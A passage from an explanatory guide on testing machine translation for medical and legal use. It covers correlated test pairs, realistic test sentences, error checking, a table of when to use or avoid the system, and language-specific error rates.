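Here m is the number of pairs per template, and ρ measures how alike the results within a template are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With 300 pairs, 30 per template and a ρ of 0.2, the effective sample size is 300 / 6.8, or about 44, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 6.6%. If ρ is 1, the test effectively has only ten trials and the bound is 26%. A test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because every template gives the same result. It is safest to use each template once or to count templates instead of pairs.

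Feinberg and colleagues used the same 14 passages in all six languages and acknowledge that their analysis doesn't account for the reuse. A passage full of hesitations may be difficult in every language, so the 84 translations provide less information than translations of 84 different passages would.

More pairs won't help if they don't resemble the real text. Invented pairs tend to be short and tidy, whereas doctors' notes contain abbreviations, typing errors and half-finished sentences. Martos and colleagues used instructions that had been issued because earlier studies had mostly tested curated text. A team can make pairs by drawing sentences at random from its own documents and changing one detail in a copy of each. It should keep the typing errors unless they make the meaning unclear.

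A test made of deliberately difficult pairs will overstate the failure rate in ordinary letters, and one made of easy pairs will understate it. A pair counts as one failure even if only one of its translations is wrong, so the number of wrong letters depends on how often doctors write the mistranslated sentence. The result applies only to the version tested, so the team needs to run the test again after an update.

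### Choosing how to use the system

If the upper bound on the rate of collapse is too high, checking the translations for lost distinctions may lower it. If up to 1% of sentences lose a distinction and the check misses 20% of those losses, up to 0.2% of sentences will have a loss that goes undetected. The 20% needs to be measured on known collapses of the same kind, and it needs its own upper bound. The 0.2% will be too low if the check was tested on obvious errors and the real ones are subtle.

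| Choice | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use freely | A loss would do little harm, or the reader would notice and could ask | Finding out which foreign articles are worth reading |
| Use with targeted checks | Only a few distinctions matter, and the bound after checking is within the limit | Appointment letters, with dates and places checked |
| Require a human translator | A loss could injure someone or cost them a right, and the test can't rule it out | Discharge instructions, asylum statements |
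| Do not use | Nobody can check the output in time, and a safer method is available | Consent to a search, when the officer has a translated form |

A human translator may correct the machine's draft or start from the source. The US health rule permits either.

In an emergency with no safer method, an unchecked translation may still be the best choice. The speaker should then use short, literal sentences and ask the other person to show or repeat what they understood. The speaker should also save the original text and the translation, neither of which the Kansas trooper could show the court.

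Whether a system is safe enough can differ by language, even within one hospital. Based on the Seattle figures, a team might reasonably use machine translation to draft Spanish instructions for a translator to correct. For Somali, where 92% of the machine-translated sections had a serious error, the translator would probably save time by translating directly from the English.
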